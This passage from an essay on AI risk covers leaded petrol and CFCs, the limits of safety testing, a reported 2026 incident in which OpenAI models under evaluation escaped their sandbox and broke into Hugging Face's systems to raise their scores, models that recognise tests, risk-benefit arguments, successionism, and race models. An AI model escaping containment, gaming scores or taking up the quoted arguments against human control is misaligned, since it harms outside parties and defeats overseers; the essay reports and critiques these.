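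New York City and several states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Frank Howard, representing Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead, answered that conditions could be controlled in a factory but not across the whole country. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Croy includes lead in petrol among the things nobody could have foreseen in 1908. By 1925 Henderson had foreseen both the harm and the difficulty of undoing it, at a time when the only obstacle to a change was two years of sales.

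Most of the public health experts at the conference nevertheless thought it unfair to ban a product without proof that it hurt the public. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers who had used leaded petrol for two years, and after seven months it found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions and that slow damage might appear later. It urged Congress to pay for further research, but Congress never did.

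Ethyl paid instead, and its medical director, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead for the next forty years. He taught that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body copes with it, and that it does no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults. Kovarik's (2005) history of the affair, *Ethyl*, also shows that the companies misled the public about alternatives. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would reduce knocking, though he had written three years earlier that alcohol and benzene reduced it. In 1923 he had estimated that lead could bring in about $36 million a year.

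The first serious challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who wanted to work out the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, and he traced it to the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding over his stand, but ice cores from the Arctic later confirmed his findings.

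In 1979, the paediatrician Herbert Needleman published a study of how lead affected children. He collected milk teeth, which store lead, from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. None of the children seemed ill, but those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, and their teachers found them more distractible. Needleman adjusted for several other differences between the families, though a comparison like this cannot fully rule them out. Later studies in other countries found the same pattern.

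American regulators began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after leaded petrol first went on sale.

Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist in industrial disease, defended leaded petrol in public while Ethyl paid him as a consultant. In private he said he could "quite agree" with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body. But he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations". Money, faith in progress and fear of foreign competition were all reasons to keep lead in petrol, while most of the harm was a very large externality that fell on city children who had no say.

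### CFCs, a harm nobody was looking for

In 1928 General Motors wanted a safer coolant for its Frigidaire refrigerators. Most refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks killed people. Midgley and his colleagues developed a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that does not burn and is barely toxic. In 1930 he demonstrated both properties to chemists by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Unlike the hand-washing, this demonstration was fair. As far as anyone could tell, CFCs were safe, and they soon spread from refrigerators to air conditioners and spray cans.

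The harm came from the quality that made them safe, which is that they hardly react with anything. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked in 1974 where all the gas went. They calculated that it would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine atoms. There, each chlorine atom (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

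Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

Midgley could hardly have found the damage to the ozone layer by testing. The first good theory of how the layer forms dates from 1930, two years after his discovery, and the damage required more of the gas than anyone had yet made. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have handled such dangers, groups ozone depletion with smog and acid rain as cases where a seemingly harmless substance did damage by a mechanism nobody had recognised. It argues that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble for regulators better than a new technology does.

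Molina and Rowland were right in 1974 that the ozone layer was in danger, but nobody foresaw the ozone hole. Scientists expected the ozone layer to lose a few per cent of its ozone over many decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the 1960s. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds.

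Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Every country has since joined. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect the hole to close in the 2060s.

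Agreement was easier than usual for several reasons. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out brought little advantage. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. Regular scientific reviews allowed governments to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. The United States also had reason to act whatever others did, because its government valued preventing skin cancers at far more than the cost of giving up CFCs. A country in that position does not face a true collective action problem, so the treaty is a limited model for AI, where a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead.

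### Unseen harm and disregarded harm

Before 1974 nobody could have acted on the danger of CFCs, because nobody knew of it. With leaded petrol, qualified people described the danger before the first sale, but the companies that stood to gain took charge of the research. When nobody has seen the harm, the remedy is more research, especially by people like Patterson who are studying something else. When people know of the harm but disregard it, a request for further study can be a way of putting off a decision. The remedy in that case is to take the research away from the seller, or to make the seller prove that the product is safe, as Henderson wanted.

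The line between unseen and known harm is not always sharp. In 1925 doctors knew that lead was a poison, but they did not know whether tiny daily doses would hurt a child. The harm from CFCs was unseen until 1974, and their makers then spent years disputing the evidence.

As with lead, specialists have described the dangers of AI in advance, and companies that profit from the product do much of the testing. But toxicologists could point to centuries of poisoned workers, while there is no past case of a superintelligence escaping human control. How that might happen is still largely theoretical, as ozone loss was in 1974. Few people building AI could call job losses unforeseen, though, since automation has been putting people out of work for two centuries.

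### What tests can show

Pinker would answer that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology. How reassuring this is depends on what tests of an AI model can establish.

Testing can show that a fault exists and put an upper limit on how common it is likely to be. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in a thousand tasks. But at a million tasks a day, it could still fail almost a thousand times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are occasional wrong answers, but 3,000 tasks are far too few to test for a failure that nobody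 can undo.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are like the real ones. The 1925 committee made a similar assumption about lead. To estimate how much lead people would breathe in the street, it relied on a laboratory test by Ethyl in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik explains that an engine stores lead only at first. When independent scientists measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had expected.

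With AI the gap between test and use can be wider, because new abilities create new situations. If a model is too weak to break out of its test environment, testers cannot tell from its clean record whether it also lacked the inclination. The next model may be the first that can choose whether to break out. Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a safety test that someone seemed to be testing it. Good behaviour during a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

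### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did damage during a test of how well they could exploit flawed software. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them score higher. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The attack lasted a weekend, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

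OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the incident to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when a task was hard. The models were trying to raise a score and did so in a way their developers did not want, which did not require the will to dominate that Pinker thinks machines lack. Their behavior is much closer to the stories about the dam and the paper clips that he considers self-refuting.

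Pinker could fairly point out that the problem was discovered in a test rather than in a hospital or a power station, that it did little damage, and that the industry took notice. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow development. But the test was supposed to take place before the model had any contact with the outside world, and it still harmed an outside company. The employee also told Booth that models had broken out before, and that OpenAI tries to patch each weakness but cannot block everything a creative model might do. Developing AI in small steps helps less if each new model can find a way out that the last one could not.

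Amodei worries about the same conduct in more capable systems. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast assumes that alignment and security improve more slowly than capability. Even if his dates are wrong, a developer can raise capability in small steps and still reach a point where a familiar kind of failure is too large to contain.

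Learning from accidents also depends on someone reporting them. OpenAI disclosed this one voluntarily. According to Booth, the new laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Most of the accident statistics that made factories and roads safer were about much smaller events.

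### Why most technologies became safer

A good deal of history supports Pinker's general point about safety. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of experience and finds that the difficulty is real but not insurmountable. Industrial countries have cut air and water pollution while their economies grew. Regulators usually acted late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they did catch up. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, through smoke or waste that chemists already understand, and in those cases nobody needs to foresee anything very surprising.

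Aviation and nuclear power are harder cases, because their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes. Both still have good safety records. According to the article, Chernobyl, by far the worst accident at a civilian reactor, will eventually have caused about 4,000 deaths. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. The article attributes the good safety records to backup systems at every level, a fairly small number of sites with expert operators, and a public so afraid of disaster that hardly anyone opposed strict controls. Engineers also learned from small failures how to prevent large ones.

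AI shares some of these advantages. A few companies train the most capable models, so there are few sites to supervise, and the Hugging Face incident was the kind of small failure that engineers can learn from. But the article lists AI among technologies so broad and loosely defined that regulators have trouble deciding what to control. It also finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people change their behaviour around a technology. The replacement of human work and human control fits that description fairly well, since it would come about through the choices of many users.

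The article also warns that a low number of deaths does not prove that people have managed a rare danger well. Thirty years without a disaster would be expected if the chance of one were one in a thousand each year, but would not be very surprising if it were one in fifty, since the chance of getting through all thirty years safely would still be about 55 per cent.

Famous failures can lead readers to greatly overestimate how often engineers miss a disaster. Writers tell the story of Thomas Midgley because two of his inventions, leaded gasoline and CFCs, turned out so badly. Hardly anyone writes about the many new materials and machines of the 1920s that did their job and hurt few people. Cases like Midgley's are still useful for understanding how a failure comes about.

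Lists of false alarms are no more representative. The introduction to Pinker's essay includes the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived, among the disasters people have imagined. Little went wrong that January, but programmers had spent years repairing old software because of the warnings, much as Merton's account of predictions would suggest. Every technological disaster in the history books also left enough people alive to write about it. With lead and CFCs, governments could still correct the mistake after sixty years. Such cases are a poor guide to the chance of a failure that would leave nobody to correct it.

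## What developers hope to gain, and those who accept being succeeded

Human extinction would kill AI developers and their families too, whereas the companies that sold leaded petrol could expect most of the harm to fall on other people. Developers who see the danger and carry on may think the possible benefits are worth the risk. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, lists Silicon Valley's promises: personalised education, a doctor and therapist available day and night, cures for all diseases and the end of poverty.

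One way to weigh such a gain against a risk is to compare expected values, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The calculation also has to include the harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent most deaths, a year's delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths.

### How much risk is growth worth?

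Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how great a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, found that the answer depends on how much better extra consumption makes people's lives. He describes this with a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is what a person consumes in a year, with today's American average set to 1, and *u* is how good that year is, with death counting as zero. The curvature γ (gamma) sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Jones chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption, in line with the usual American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

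With γ = 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life today scores 6, a year with twice the consumption scores 6.5, and the score approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. With γ = 1, economists replace the formula with a logarithm, 6 + ln *c*, which rises slowly but has no upper limit.

Jones first supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year it runs. He says he made up the risk figures. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when a 1 per cent chance of losing everything cancels out 10 per cent growth. With γ = 1, people reach that point after 40 years. By then they are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a total risk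 of 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should never turn the AI on with either value of γ.

In a second version, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept in return for different benefits.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth and lives twice as long |
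|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ = 2, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because life already scores 6 out of a possible 7 and ordinary growth would in time supply much of the missing point. Once Jones discounts the future, life without AI averages 6.5, and going from 6.5 to 7 is worth a risk of one in fourteen. With γ = 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited wealth, a result Jones finds unappealing. Most economists who use this function assume a γ above 1.

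The case for taking a large risk with AI rests mostly on medicine, because the years of life people might gain can be weighed directly against the years they might lose. More money adds little to the welfare of someone who is already rich, but another century of life adds a lot. With γ = 2, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of about 26 per cent even if AI did nothing for growth. A developer who mainly expects AI to make people richer should therefore accept a risk of a few per cent at most, while one who expects it to defeat ageing could accept several times as much.

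### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, later took the medical argument much further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

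His simplest calculation gives the average person alive today 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly chance of dying would be so low that they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

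This figure matters less than it seems to, because it compares launching now with never launching, which hardly anyone proposes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think humanity should build superintelligence one day. Bostrom's model of when to launch is more useful. About 2.5 per cent of the people alive today die in each year of waiting, but safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Suppose it reduces the risk by a tenth every year. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by only one percentage point, so an immediate launch is better for people alive today. If it starts at 50 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of just over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

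People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better as well as longer. People who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom's rough advice is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety by studying the real system.

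### One gamble, two answers

A smaller benefit would justify much less risk. Suppose AI would cure some common diseases but not affect ageing, so that people alive today would live for another 44 years on average instead of 40. At a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, the average person could expect 0.95 × 44 = 41.8 years, which is more than the 40 expected without AI. At 15 per cent, the figure falls to 0.85 × 44 = 37.4 years. The gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below about 9 per cent.

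The head of the company that would launch this AI also has 40 years left and would gain four more from the cures. But success would also make her one of the richest and most powerful people alive and give her a place in history, which she values as much as 20 more years of life. At the 15 per cent risk, launching is worth 0.85 × 64 = 54.4 years to her, compared with the 40 she has now. She would accept any risk up to 37.5 per cent.

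The same launch shortens everyone else's life by an average of 2.6 years. Across eight billion people, that adds up to more than 20 billion years of life lost, compared with her gain of about 14 years. She can choose to launch without misjudging the odds or wishing anyone harm, because she counts only her own death and the deaths of others are an externality. If she also expects a rival to launch when she does not, holding back would give up the prize and avoid little of the danger.

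In most industries the law narrows this gap. A company that poisons its neighbours has to pay them, which gives it a reason to care about their health. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Even in a smaller catastrophe, the damages could exceed anything a developer could pay. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than a hundred times what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the threat of damages gives them little reason to fear the worst outcomes more than ordinary bankruptcy.

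But money alone is a poor explanation for why a rich founder would risk death. In Jones's model, people value their lives more as they grow richer, so billionaires should be among the most cautious people. The founder in the example takes the gamble because she values power and a place in history so highly. A founder who hoped to live for centuries would have another reason to take it. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he leaves who gains out of his calculations.

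Binder's earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), supports a similar conclusion. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. He worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because a safer design could persuade a selfish developer to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

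Employees hope for smaller rewards. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier developers off the record, and in a conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026 she described their motives as a mixture of optimism about humanity, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and a wish to avoid falling into a "permanent underclass" once machines do most of the work. When she asked researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old to do, nearly all had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left. A well-paid job building AI can look like the safest option to somebody who expects AI to replace most people at work, even though taking the job helps bring that replacement closer.

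### What the sums leave out

A patient consents before a surgeon operates, but nobody has asked most of the people whom a failed launch would kill. By Bostrom's own account, they would not all want the same launch date. A date that suits an 80-year-old with cancer could be far too risky for her granddaughter. Bostrom could fairly answer that the sick have not agreed to a delay either. But doctors usually treat acting without consent differently from delaying without consent, and a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would improve his odds.

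Some people might not want the benefits developers hope for. Sun says that many Americans tell pollsters they do not want to live forever, and that most want to keep working rather than live on a state income. She adds that when AI companies promise to cure cancer, people ask her where the cure is.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. It considers only people alive now, for whom a ten-year delay is long. If humanity could last for thousands of generations, ten years is a small sacrifice for a better chance that those generations will exist. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, counting future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. When he posted the newer paper on a discussion forum, he warned that nobody could settle the best date without considering matters he had left out.

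Counting future people can make the calculation more or less cautious. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at γ = 2. But if AI would also double lifespans, it rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the extra years. This follows from the assumptions, but few people would accept a nine in ten chance that those generations never exist in exchange for longer lives if they do. That is a good reason to distrust the method when the stakes are this large.

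Jones also points out that his planner considers killing a tenth of the population for certain no better or worse than taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks in the table are too high.

Bostrom's simplest model treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40, yet he admits that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When he adjusts for this reluctance using a figure from health economics, the best launch dates move later, but not dramatically.

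In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström is older than most people alive, so by Bostrom's logic he should be keener than most to see superintelligence soon, but he says he worries that AI could keep him from reaching 65.

These objections show that the gamble's appeal depends on whose lives count, how much longer AI could make them, and who gets to decide, but not that a developer who accepts it is irrational. People who agree about the probability of extinction can still disagree on those three questions, so better forecasts would not settle whether to take the gamble.

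### Those who would welcome a successor

Everyone discussed so far treats human extinction as what happens if a bet is lost. A few people in AI would not see it as simply a loss, because they think machines could be worthy successors. Critics and some supporters call them successionists.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, a book about machines that would outgrow their makers. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec says he is less alarmed than many because he considers such machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Parents expect their children to outlive them, and most would be unhappy if they did not. On this view, machines that carry on human knowledge would inherit the future from us in a similar way.

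Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them, in a war that could kill billions. He still leaned towards the Cosmists because he thought creating such minds was a magnificent goal, which makes him an unusually clear exception to the rule that people do not want what they fear.

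The most eminent successionist today is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. He made the case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and again in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

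1. No government or organisation runs the world according to a single shared view.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The successors might be AI systems or humans enhanced by AI. Zador and LeCun, who expect machines to have no drive to dominate, would reject the fourth step. The third step depends on the political claim that nobody will manage to stop the research. But even if all four steps are true, succession would be inevitable and could still be bad.

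Sutton has other reasons for welcoming it. Understanding the mind is an ancient human ambition, and he thinks people should be proud to achieve it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things it designs rather than copies. He also thinks the present state of humanity is "pretty bad", so he is less afraid of change than someone content with the way things are. In a February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

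Sutton's moral argument against controlling powerful AI systems is that it would be wrong to treat them as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. This argument has some force if the machines can suffer or have interests of their own, but otherwise turning them off would not be cruel to them.

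Patel agreed that succession was likely but did not find it reassuring. He said that future Nazis would be human too, and nobody would feel comfortable handing them power merely because they were relatives. He suggested treating AI systems as good parents treat their children, by giving them sound values without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is a large concession, because if most people refuse to hand over control, any succession would fail his own test.

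Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view, though the evidence comes mainly from other people. Around 2015 he argued about AI with Elon Musk, then his friend. Musk told a jury in Oakland in April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk's testimony, reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk says he helped found OpenAI because of this conversation.

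*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a milder version from The New York Times. In that version, Page says that humans will merge with machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources and the best will win, while Musk is the one who says that the machines will destroy humanity. Both accounts include the insult, but Page accepts extinction outright only in Musk's. Musk's account deserves some caution because he was suing OpenAI when he testified and runs a competing developer.

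Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans in consciousness and moral value that we would want it to take over. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry it further and have experiences better than any human can imagine, he asked, should we not let it? Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the audience applauded loudly. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he did not mind if humans failed to survive, because AI learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

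### The case against succession

Yudkowsky and Soares share some of this outlook. They say they care about all kinds of minds, including those that run on computer chips and have nothing like human values. They hope humanity will one day create minds greater than its own, and they would consider it dystopian if the future were frozen in twenty-first-century values. But they say that killing everyone who stands in the way of a future with greater minds is the behaviour of a supervillain.

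They also think the successionists would not get what they want. A superintelligence might have no conscious experience. Even if it were conscious, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other happy minds, because most possible minds do not value variety or the welfare of others. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. No two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch, so the complexity and intelligence that survive have lost everything that made them worth having.

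This is a strong answer to anyone who would welcome whatever machine wins. Faggella can accept most of it, since his definition of a worthy successor requires consciousness. But he needs a way to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one before it takes over, and there is no agreed test for consciousness, even for existing systems. A mistake would also be permanent, so anyone who takes the idea of a worthy successor seriously has good reason to want AI development to go slowly.

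Kulveit, an AI researcher, tries to explain why people find the idea of being succeeded by AI attractive. Kulveit argues that most people who make AI more capable know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that our successors deserve the world relieves this tension, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes rather than villains. Kulveit adds that more common beliefs also relieve it, such as the belief that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build powerful AI first.

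One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that this explains a belief without showing it to be false. People could explain fear of AI the same way, as the thrill of knowing a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that questions of value are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything. The commenter is right that a convenient belief may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to check the arguments carefully.

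Kulveit offers his own arguments in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some handover might one day be good, then treating it as support for the handover that is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. He also argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before deciding anything so final, and that succession would in practice require force or trickery because most people want their children to inherit the future. This last argument repeats the consent objection, which is stronger here because someone who gambles on a cure hopes everyone will benefit, while a successionist may be content with an outcome in which nobody survives.

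### How common the view is

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers on whether they would accept human extinction if worthy machines survived. Vox says this view is not a fringe one and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, though those who attended did not necessarily share it. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Vox also mentions investors who have praised "effective accelerationism", a movement whose founder, Guillaume Verdon, says it has no particular loyalty to biological life. Some of these investors may like the call for faster technology without having thought much about whether humans would survive it.

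David Price's Wall Street Journal essay calls the successionists "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and says their position is niche but has some influential believers. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* made it sound more sinister. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell told fellow safety researchers, a group not typical of the industry, that most of them think human control is essential, while some people argue for getting rid of humans altogether.

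Sun has probably spoken at length to more of the relevant people than any of these writers, and she does not think the view is common at AI companies. She more often hears a milder version, which is about human control rather than human existence. One man at a conference told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys are still running the show". Another said he was more interested in what AI systems would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

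If Sun is right, a wish for human extinction explains very little of why people build AI. Most builders want people to survive but are willing to risk that they won't. Still, so few people can build the most capable systems that even an uncommon opinion among them may affect what they build. Sun's more immediate worry is that it is hard to agree on safety rules with influential people who do not care whether humans stay in charge.

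## How a race leads each developer to cut safety

A developer who wants people to survive and stay in charge may still cut safety for fear that a rival will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety such a developer would give up. The model appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers still build on it.

### A race between equal teams

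In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

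The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point, which will seldom make up for a lack of skill. If µ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat the most capable one if it cuts its safety level by slightly more than 0.1.

A team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

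Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. This is less odd than it sounds, because researchers may know what staff and computers they have without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), there is a gain and a loss:

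- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The team therefore expects to gain ε*se*/µ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous, which matters if the team would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when the two are equal:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

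If µ is at least *en*, cutting does not pay and everyone takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

If two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time, which raises its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster.

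With five such teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Each team has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Lower enmity reduces the risk. If *e* is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no disaster, though five teams still face a 60 per cent chance of one.

### Why knowing more makes it worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew where they stood in the race. The table gives the chance of disaster in their model when µ is 1.

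| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). With two teams and an enmity of 1, that is *x*/2. The strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the level that everyone chose in ignorance, and every weaker team chooses less. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it seldom pays for the risks it takes. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. In general, as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance is

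1 − (*n* × µ) / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

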